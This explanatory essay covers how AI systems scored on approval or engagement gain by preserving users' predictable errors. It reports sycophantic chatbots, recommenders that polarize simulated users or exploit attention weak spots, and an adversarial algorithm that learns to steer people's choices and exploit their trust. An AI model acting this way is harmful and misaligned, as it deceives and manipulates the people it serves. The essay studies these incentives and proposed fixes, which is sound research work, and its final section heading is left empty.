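# Incentives for AI systems to preserve rather than correct predictable human errors

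## What it means for a system to profit from a user's error

People make some mistakes so regularly that a computer system can predict them. When a system is scored on users' ratings, clicks or purchases, it can score higher by leaving such a mistake in place than by correcting it. This problem occurs in chatbots, recommendation feeds, tutoring software and retail finance.

A user asks a chatbot for an opinion on their plan for a café. The plan is decent, but less likely to succeed than the user believes. The chatbot could praise the concept and suggest some changes to the menu, or it could point out that the rent is high for the expected sales and that many cafés like this one close. The user can give either reply a thumbs-up, but the first would probably get more of them.

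People's tendency to overrate their own ventures is well documented. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, analysed answers from 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Kryptonite of Smart Decisions?*, 81% of them put their chance of success at 70% or higher, and 33% put it at 100%. The average answer was therefore at least about 67%, even if everyone else answered zero, while roughly half of new American companies fail within five years. The comparison is rough because the survey and the failure rate come from different periods and success is not the same as survival, though survival is the easier of the two to achieve.

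A chatbot could often give the café owner useful bad news. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, cites evidence that AI evaluations of startup plans correlate with those of experienced investors. It also warns that founders may mistake a fluent, detailed assessment for an objective one and check less themselves. As an extreme example, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) quotes a chatbot message calling a user's idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In those logs, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The logs come from conversations that had already gone badly wrong, so they don't show how often this happens in general.

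The café owner's overconfidence is a *stable error*, meaning a mistake in belief or choice that a person makes regularly enough for a system to predict it. A system can gain little from random slips because they have no consistent direction. A system *preserves* a stable error when it leaves the error in place, *exploits* it when it acts so as to gain from it, and *corrects* it when it acts so that the person no longer makes it. The reply about the menu preserves the error, even if every word of it is true. The chatbot would exploit the error if the company behind it also sold a launch package and the chatbot recommended that package mainly to users with inflated hopes. Correction requires a change in the user's thinking, so an accurate warning that the user dismisses does not correct the error.

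A system can profit from a user's error without anyone intending it to. An *optimizer* is any process that adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a score. Examples include model training, a product test that shows two versions to different users and keeps the one that scores higher, and a firm's pricing. If replies that open with praise score slightly higher among overconfident users, the optimizer shifts the system towards such replies, even if no engineer ever thought about flattery.

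In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. They distinguish incentive from intent, which they take to require something like reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves an objective. One of their examples is a recommender that steers people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they feel they have already invested time in it. They also note that a system may fail to act on an incentive because it had too little data, training or capacity. An incentive is therefore a reason to check for the behaviour, but it does not prove that the behaviour occurs.

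### Approval, outcomes and honest forecasts

The thumbs-up is an *approval score*, as are star ratings and choices between two answers. Approval scores are based on how much the user or rater likes the output at the time. An *outcome measure* is based on what happens to the user afterwards, such as their result on a test taken without help or the quality of a purchase. Approval scores arrive in seconds and cost almost nothing, whereas a café takes years to succeed or fail, which presumably explains much of the appeal of approval scores. The two kinds of measure often agree, but they differ when the user is wrong and would rather not hear it.

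For beliefs, the relevant outcome is *calibration*, the match between a person's stated confidence in their beliefs and how often those beliefs are true. When a well-calibrated person holds claims at 70% confidence, 70% of them turn out true. Calibration alone is a weak standard, though. If half of all new companies survive, a forecaster who answers 50% for every company is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular café will survive.

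A *proper scoring rule* asks for more. It is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster's best expected score comes from reporting the true probability. The oldest example is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

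Under a squared penalty, a forecaster does best by reporting the probability they believe. If the true probability is q, the expected loss from forecasting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Not every natural-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, a forecaster who believed in a 60% chance would do best to say 100%, because the expected penalty would be 0.40, compared with 0.48 for the honest answer.

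*Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the same split for long runs of forecasts. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score, which measures how far each forecast is from the event's actual frequency across the times the forecaster gave it, and a refinement score, which measures the remaining uncertainty. The forecaster who always says 50% has a perfect calibration score but a poor refinement score. Researchers already use such rules to train language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of them as training rewards, including the Brier score. All five are proper, but they emphasize different parts of the probability range.

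### How ratings become behaviour

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces it with a thermostat. The program can turn a heater on or off, and it earns one point when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and none otherwise. It starts by switching the heater at random. Over many rounds, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm, because doing so earns more points. The training doesn't measure comfort, so if the thermometer were beside the heater, the program would learn to score well while leaving the room chilly.

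Developers of language models cannot directly measure how good an answer is, so they build a measure from human judgements. *Preference training*, which most people call RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a single score. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the starting model.

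The standard way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = reward of A − reward of B

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is about 73%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the reward model applies the formula in reverse, estimating the difference from the raters' choices. If raters choose A in 62 comparisons out of 100, the fitted difference is about 0.5.

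The formula doesn't include the raters' reasons for choosing A. They may have liked its accuracy, its warmth or its agreement with them. Suppose A agrees with a user who is wrong and B corrects that user. The reward model's *reward tilt* is then the amount by which it scores A above B, and training pushes the language model in the direction of the tilt. This is one route to *sycophancy*, which means endorsing a user's stated or implied view because the user holds it, even when it is wrong. Lambert describes the reward in this kind of training as "at best a proxy objective".

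### A worked example with invented numbers

In an invented example, a café owner puts the chance that the café will still be open in five years at 90%, when the true probability is 60%. If the AI system agrees, the owner stays at 90%, and the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If the system corrects the error, the owner moves to 60%, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the squared miscalibration, (0.9 − 0.6)². Users rate agreement at 4.5 stars and correction at 4.0.

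| Reply | Owner's belief afterwards | Expected Brier loss | Squared miscalibration | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| Corrects | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 4.0 |

A system that maximizes ratings preserves the error, because agreement earns 4.5 and correction earns 4.0. If the score is instead the rating minus w times the squared miscalibration, agreement earns 4.5 − 0.09w and correction still earns 4.0, so correction scores higher once w exceeds 0.5 / 0.09, or about 5.6. The designer can set this up without knowing the 60% by subtracting w times the owner's whole Brier loss, which requires only the owner's forecast and the eventual result. The threshold is the same on average, because the extra 0.24 in the Brier loss applies to both replies.

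A chatbot can also correct the owner's belief only partway. If the rating falls in a straight line from 4.5 to 4.0 as the owner's belief drops from 90% to 60%, the highest-scoring reply leaves the owner at about 75% when w = 5.6 and about 64% when w = 20. Under that assumption, a heavier penalty shrinks the error but never completely removes it.

Real ratings show a gap of roughly this size, though it is harder to interpret. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot. Mean satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.76 for the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement and 4.41 for the version with no added instruction. In the café example, this gap would raise the threshold for w from 5.6 to about 7.2. But the instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so it is unclear how much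 of the gap came from contradicting users. The topics, such as a four-day working week, were also matters of opinion. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a separate test, where the accuracy-first version answered 81.9% of questions correctly after repeated pushback and the default version 59.6%.

However, users rated the versions instructed to flatter no higher than the default, so extra flattery may stop raising ratings fairly soon. In a second study, 198 other people revised emails using the chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions of the chatbot.

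### Who decides what counts as an error?

The café example was easy because it fixed the true probability in advance. In practice, someone has to judge whether the user is making a mistake or simply wants something the observer would not. The café owner may know the odds and want to try anyway, or may have wanted encouragement that evening and planned to see an accountant in the morning. In either case, a chatbot that talks the owner out of the café has overruled a preference rather than corrected an error.

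A system might be able to work out what people want by watching what they do. *Inverse reinforcement learning* attempts this by looking for a reward function, a list of goals and their weights, that explains a person's behaviour. Economists have independently pursued the same aim. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find the same obstacle in each, namely that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Both fields also tend to assume that people act rationally on their preferences, but human error puts that assumption in doubt.

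Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe a person as a reward function, which holds what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their short proof uses the planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants.

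So the café owner's actions fit three different theories. The owner may want nothing and merely behave this way, may want exactly what the owner does at every step and never err, or may want the opposite and err every time. More observation will not show which theory is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer has perfect knowledge of the person's behaviour.

Choosing the simplest explanation would not rule out the three absurd theories, which Armstrong and Mindermann find are among the simplest available. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and each absurd theory needs little more than a copy of the behaviour itself. A sensible account has to contain much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more for chocolate than for wine. They argue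 for this last step but label it a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a reasonable programming language. A firmer companion result is that reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible account produces a new account that is about equally simple and predicts the same actions.

Their poker example shows without mathematics that the same move can serve opposite goals. Alice holds a very strong hand, and Bob, who can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. Watching her play other hands would help a human observer tell which, but human observers already assume a lot about people.

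Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about what people are likely to want, and about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about each other's irrationality, so they must share many of these assumptions. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives the example that someone red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Once researchers assume a model of how wants lead to actions, they can again infer what people want from what they do, but the inference is only as good as the model. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour "incredibly complex".

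The result still allows claims of error, but each claim needs a stated standard from outside the behaviour, and some standards are much easier to defend than others. A buyer who overlooks a fee they would have refused had they noticed it has made a mistake by their own standard. It is much harder to say whether someone who spends two hours on a video feed has made a mistake.

A wrong standard causes harm in two ways. A system that treats every purchase as proof of a preference will count a successful manipulation as a satisfied customer, a risk Armstrong and Mindermann raise about advertising. They also raise the risk that a system confident it knows better than people has a reason to take decisions away from them. Even accurate knowledge of human error can be used against people. Gorman and Armstrong argue that a system that knows only what people want has to offer them something of value,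 while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them without giving anything back.

For any particular system, then, there are four questions to ask:

1. Who makes the error, and by what standard is it an error?
2. What does the optimizer score?
3. Does leaving the error in place score higher than correcting it?
4. Which objective or evaluation would reward correction?

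## Video and social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so it has to choose which to show first. Most large platforms predict how each user will respond to each post and put the posts with the strongest predicted response at the top. These responses, which include clicks, likes, replies and time spent watching, are collectively called *engagement*. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

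High engagement can come from enjoyment or from a mistake. A platform records a complete view both when someone finishes a video because they love the story and when a cliffhanger keeps them watching ten minutes longer than they wanted.

### A simulated video recommender

Gorman and Armstrong built a small simulation in which these two reasons for watching come apart. Each day a recommender picks one video for a user from 1,000 randomly generated ones, and it earns a point if the user watches to the end. Five numbers between 0 and 1 describe features that people enjoy, such as genre and storyline. Five more describe tricks that hold attention, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has ten corresponding numbers, five for tastes and five for weak spots. The chance that the user watches the whole video is

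P(watch) = exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

where d_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and d_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weak spots. The user's payoff from watching is

10 − 100 d_R²

Doing something else has a payoff of 0, so a video is worth watching only if d_R² is below 0.1. The tricks affect whether the user watches but don't appear in the payoff.

A recommender that has all ten of the user's numbers and picks the video they are most likely to finish gets its videos watched about 77% of the time and leaves the user at about −2.4. One that always picks the video closest to the user's tastes gets only 46% watched, but leaves the user at about +3.

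These figures follow fairly directly from the set-up. A 77% chance of watching means the two squared distances add up to about 0.26. Tastes and tricks enter the formula in the same way, so each contributes about 0.13, and a watched video leaves the user about 3 points worse off. Counting unwatched days as zero brings the average to −2.4. The recommender that serves tastes has only five numbers to match instead of ten, so it can find a much closer match among 1,000 videos. The tricks in the videos it chooses are random with respect to this user, which accounts for nearly all of the lost views.

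The gap therefore depends on two modelling choices, that tricks influence what people watch as much as tastes do but add nothing to what they gain, and that a video with the right tricks is no more likely to suit the user's tastes. The negative sign depends on a third choice, the 10 in the payoff formula. With 20, the same viewing patterns would leave users at about +5 under the first recommender and +8 under the second. Above about 27, the recommender that exploits weak spots would be better for users because they would watch more videos. The simulation shows how an engagement score can reward exploiting a stable error, but it can't be used to estimate how much real feeds harm their users.

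Gorman and Armstrong also ran recommenders that had to learn about the user from viewing data. One started with only the user's tastes. It did the least harm at first, then became worse for the user as it gradually learned their weak spots too. Another started with only the weak spots and became less harmful as it learned the user's tastes. Both moved towards −2.4. More data about a user can help or hurt them, depending on what the recommender was missing.

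### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The simulated user comes back every day, however bad the videos are. Real users can leave, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out how much this protects them. They compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

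Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, called the content's *moreishness*. If it does, the user continues without thinking; otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

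A session then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the reflective self is still interested and gains v − W per item. In the second, it has had enough but can't leave until the impulsive self lets go. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average and costs W per item. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

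The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table shows the formulas' results for invented feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items watched | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
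| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of ten items, but one gives the user a value of 10 and the other gives no value, so the platform can't tell them apart by session length. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, session length rises steadily until the user abruptly quits.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value. Moreish content can also be good, and if value and moreishness rise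 together, the user may gain from some increase in both before further increases start to hurt.

The platform's goal in this model is to make its users happy. It fails because it treats what they do as what they prefer, so removing the profit motive would not be enough to fix it. The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones. Any claim of error needs a normative assumption of this kind, but someone who thinks people plan too much and play too little could reasonably reject this one.

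### How a feed learns from its own effects

The discussion so far has treated users' tastes as fixed, but in practice a feed trains on behaviour that its earlier versions helped to produce. Suppose a user clicks on 12% of the political posts they see and 10% of the cooking posts.

1. The ranking favours politics slightly, so the next 100 posts include 80 about politics and 20 about cooking.
2. The user clicks on about ten political posts and two cooking posts.
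3. Those clicks become training data. A system that counts clicks finds that the user likes politics five times as much as cooking.
4. The next feed contains almost no cooking, so the user has little chance to show an interest in it.

A better system divides clicks by posts shown and recovers the original rates of 12% and 10%. But the 80 political posts may have changed the user's tastes. If they now click on 15% of political posts, that rate is accurate, yet it doesn't show that the feed helped create the interest. The loop can extend to choices that look entirely deliberate. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts they have seen in their feeds, so over time the ranking shapes which accounts a user follows.

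*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) identifies the incentive in this loop. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Its users can become easier to predict because their interests change or because the unpredictable ones leave.

They tested this with a simulated news site. By design, showing a story always raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top story used the site less. The recommender trained only on predicting the next click. In half of the runs, they added an outer process that trained 20 copies of the recommender side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In those runs, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further,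 and the mix of readers changed sooner. A recommender whose readers had become predictable scored well, so it was copied, without any part of the system having to plan this. Companies that test several versions of a feed and keep the winner run a similar process, though usually with less direct control over the model.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the copies among separate groups of readers, so that no copy would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked on two very simple test problems but failed on the simulated news site.

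### Recommenders that plan ahead

The incentive is stronger when a recommender trains on the total engagement from a long series of recommendations, because it can then score higher by getting fewer clicks now if that makes the user click more later. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built an example with 30 recommendations and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Evans and Kasirzadeh assumed that articles from the opposing side make partisan users more partisan, up to a maximum click rate of 75%.

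Showing this user only left-wing articles would earn about 12 clicks if nothing changed. If, for illustration, eight right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the maximum, those eight would earn about one click, but the remaining 22 left-wing articles would earn about 16. The trained recommender learned a similar strategy for both left-wing and right-wing users. It used roughly the first quarter of the series to identify the user's side, the second quarter to show mainly articles from the other side, and the second half to show articles the user now agreed with even more strongly. Centrists could not be polarized in the simulation, and the recommender mostly showed them centrist articles.

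However, a much cruder method earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the series and then stuck with whichever had done best. Training repeatedly settled on manipulation even though it gained little over this method. This suggests that systems may manipulate people even when there is little to gain, although the simulated users are far simpler than real ones.

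Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to remove the reward for changing users. Their method first trains a model on past interactions to predict how users' tastes would change under a new recommender. It then compares those changes with changes that the designers consider safe. One reference point is the user's initial tastes. Another is the tastes the user would have developed with a feed of random items, which Carroll and colleagues use as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The new training objective is

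engagement + a × (value by initial tastes) + b × (value by random-feed tastes)

where a and b are weights that the designer chooses. The two added terms score the items the user picked by asking how much they would have been worth to a person whose tastes the recommender had not moved. A recommender that makes someone love what they used to dislike gains on the first term and loses on the others.

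Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who behave more predictably when they hold certain tastes, which gives a long-term recommender an incentive to push them toward those tastes. The researchers weighted all three terms equally. The table shows total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
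| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 8% compared with the short-term recommender and about 30% compared with the unpenalized long-term one. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, which seems an understatement, because a company already using the long-term kind would lose the 30%. They obtained similar results when the recommender trained on a learned model of users instead of the simulated users. Still, they chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and real tastes may change in ways that their model of users would miss.

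The penalty is less suited to stable errors, because it discourages a recommender from creating new errors but also penalizes shifts that improve someone's tastes or beliefs. A user who starts out liking quack remedies and loses interest after watching good medical videos has moved away from their initial tastes, and perhaps from where a random feed would have left them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system should not try to keep preferences static, and they include the random-feed term partly for that reason. Even so, such an objective is much better at protecting users from the recommender than at rewarding it for correcting their errors.

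### What people say about the tweets they get

Milli and colleagues studied what a real ranking algorithm selected, rather than a simulated one. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

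The engagement ranking selected tweets that were angrier than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. Participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them. Overall, participants still wanted the ranking's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the most recent ones by 0.18.

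Milli and colleagues cite Twitter's own experiments, which found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the site. The ranking therefore raised use while selecting political tweets that people said they wanted less. That fits the two-selves model, but people may also say they dislike angry tweets because it is the respectable answer. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. Its participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

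Milli and colleagues then sorted each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said they wanted more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who wrongly thinks their opponents have no good arguments would see fewer of those arguments in this feed. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore reduce one stable error, spending time on things they don't value, while preserving another, misjudging their opponents. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem. There may also have been few civil tweets from the other side to choose from, since each person had only about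 20 tweets and half of them had been picked for engagement.

### Experiments that changed the feed

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report what they call the first direct comparison of several alternative rankings on several real platforms. They used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Each participant got either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. A fourth showed posts that defied political stereotypes, and the fifth added news from credible sources.

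Together, the alternative rankings reduced the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The effect is small, but Stray and colleagues note that the gap has widened by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a ranking that makes people less hostile doesn't have to reduce engagement. But participants' well-being did not detectably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a company that judged these rankings by an approval score might have dropped them.

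Earlier experiments make it hard to predict which changes will matter. Stray and colleagues summarize a series of studies run with Meta, in which restoring chronological order, removing reshared posts or demoting like-minded sources had no detectable effect on polarization. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues demoted polarizing posts on Twitter for ten days and narrowed the gap in warmth by 2.1 degrees. Removing engagement from the ranking may do little if people still see much the same posts.

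Other researchers have let users say what they want in their feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed people about their wishes, asked about cases they hadn't considered, and produced a feed from their answers. 48% of participants preferred that feed, 29% preferred the alternative and 23% were neutral. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults were mostly more satisfied with news feeds they had curated than with one that maximized engagement.

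*Compass* (2026) tested a feed with built-in prompts that ask users to reflect on what they are watching. Users with the prompts spent 59% of their watch time on content they had asked to see more of, compared with 21% for users without them. Yet their ratings of whether the time was well spent were not significantly higher. This suggests that people can get more of what they asked for without feeling that their time was better spent, although the study was small and could have missed a real improvement.

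### Do retention and surveys already solve the problem?

A platform could reply that it has to serve users' real interests, not just win the next click, because users who regret their time will eventually leave. Gorman and Armstrong themselves say that serving true preferences is in a company's long-term interest, and note that Netflix moved from ratings to engagement and eventually to retention, meaning whether customers stay. Many platforms also run satisfaction surveys.

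The two-selves model supports part of this reply. Suppose that half of the users in the earlier table have something better to do, worth 1.2 per item instead of 1. At a moreishness of 0.8, these users quit, while the others watch nine items. Sessions among the remaining users have grown from five items to nine, but a platform that also counts the users who quit would see that the average has fallen to 4.5 and recognize its mistake.

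But it would not go back to the starting point, because the highest total comes from making the feed as moreish as the busier users will tolerate, at a little over eight items each. The value to the busier users then falls from 4 to zero, and the value to the others falls from 5 to about 1.7. The need to retain users stops the platform from making them worse off than if they had never opened the app, but it protects them very little beyond that.

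People may also return to an app out of habit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's work on digital addiction as evidence that people have self-control problems with social media, and suggest that habit formation may play a major role in overuse. Their own model doesn't include habits. If using an app today makes a person more likely to open it tomorrow, retention partly measures the strength of that habit. Optimizing for retention also requires a longer planning horizon, which is what gave the simulated recommenders a reason to change their users.

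The Twitter audit offers a modest test. Milli and colleagues expected the engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and people presumably return to things that make them feel good. Readers were 0.12 standard deviations happier but also 0.27 standard deviations angrier. This was the only one of the five main predictions that failed. The audit recorded readers' feelings about single tweets, so it can't show whether they stayed on Twitter or were glad they did.

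Surveys measure what users want more directly than clicks do, but they produce far less data. Milli and colleagues say that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, which leaves engagement as the main target for ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the few survey answers available to check whether engagement is a reliable measure. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they had meant to stay. In the table, the user with a moreishness of 0.8 wanted five items and watched nine, so four were unwanted. Minimizing unwanted items would be a poor goal, because the number reaches zero when nobody opens the app. Platforms can also check without a survey by suggesting breaks, since a user who leaves as soon as a break interrupts the feed had probably already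 had enough.

All of these methods depend on users noticing the mistake. People usually know by morning that they stayed up too late, but someone who has seen a false headline several times may find it more believable and still rate the session highly. Krueger and colleagues built this effect of repetition on belief into their simulated news site. Finding that error takes an outcome measure, such as a test of what people know about current events. Stray and colleagues included such a test, and their five rankings together had no detectable effect on the results, even though one of the five added articles from 95 credible news sources.

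## Nudges chosen by a learning algorithm

Feeds change which items people see, while a *nudge* changes how options are presented, in a way that shifts people's choices without forbidding any option or changing its price much. For example, an employer can enroll new employees in a pension plan and let them opt out. A *boost* improves the person's own competence, for example through a lesson on how savings grow.

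Automatic enrolment works because people tend to stick with the default. It can serve employees well, but it leaves that tendency intact. An employee who never got round to leaving a good plan would probably not leave an expensive one either. Many nudges likewise depend on a stable error and preserve it, even while they help the person who makes it.

Human designers usually start from a bias that psychologists have already described. A learning algorithm can find one for itself.

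### Training an algorithm to steer people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built an algorithm that learns to steer people by trial and error. Learning this way takes far more practice than volunteers could provide, so they trained the algorithm on a simulated person.

They began by recording people doing a task in the ordinary way and training a small neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far and updates it after every choice. Training minimizes

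L = −Σ log(probability the network gave to the choice the person made)

added up over every choice by every person. This is another proper scoring rule, the logarithmic one, and it rewards the network for predicting people's mistakes as well as their sensible choices.

They then froze the network and trained a second program, called the adversary, to play against it. In each round, the adversary reads the running summary and selects what the simulated person will see or earn. It scores when the simulated person does what the researchers chose as the target. Like the recommenders that plan ahead, it trains on its total score over the session. When a real participant takes over, the network stops choosing and only tracks the participant's choices for the adversary.

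In the choice task, participants repeatedly picked one of two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each pick, the adversary set whether each square would pay. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so neither was better overall, and it scored a point whenever the participant picked the target square. The network had learned from 484 earlier participants. The 157 new participants picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

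In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards by placing them on turns when the person would miss them. If the person strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people would try the other square, get nothing and go straight back, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each visit.

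The second task tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for most of them but hold back for one in ten. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, without information about how each participant was doing. Even so, the 139 participants who saw its sequences made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People in the earlier data had slipped more often late in the session, so the adversary moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, perhaps because people can stay alert for one short stretch.

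The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, the participant received 20 units of money and could give some to a partner. The researchers tripled that amount, and the partner decided how much to return. The adversary, trained on a network fitted to 232 earlier players, played the partner. One version was rewarded for its own earnings. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Against 209 participants, it earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

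Another version lost points for any gap between the two players' total earnings. If the participant hands over x units, repaying 2x − 10 gives both players the same amount for that round. If x is 10, the partner returns 10 of the tripled 30, and both end up with 20. If x is below 5, no repayment can close the gap. This version therefore repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, then repaid roughly in proportion to them. With 155 participants, it produced a smaller gap than either the random partner or the profit-seeking one.

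The two versions learned from the same model of people and differed only in their objective. The fair version treated participants much better, but its objective rewarded improving their judgement about whom to trust no more than the greedy version's did.

Some of these manipulations go beyond nudging. Reordering shapes is close to a nudge, but in the choice task the adversary also controlled the timing of payments, and in the trust game it was the other player. The stakes were also small. More importantly, nobody gave the adversary a description of people's biases, so an optimizer can evidently exploit a stable error without anyone having identified it first. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the adversary's strategies draw on generalized forms of familiar cognitive biases, but they leave the exact relationship to future research.

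### How much the model of the person matters

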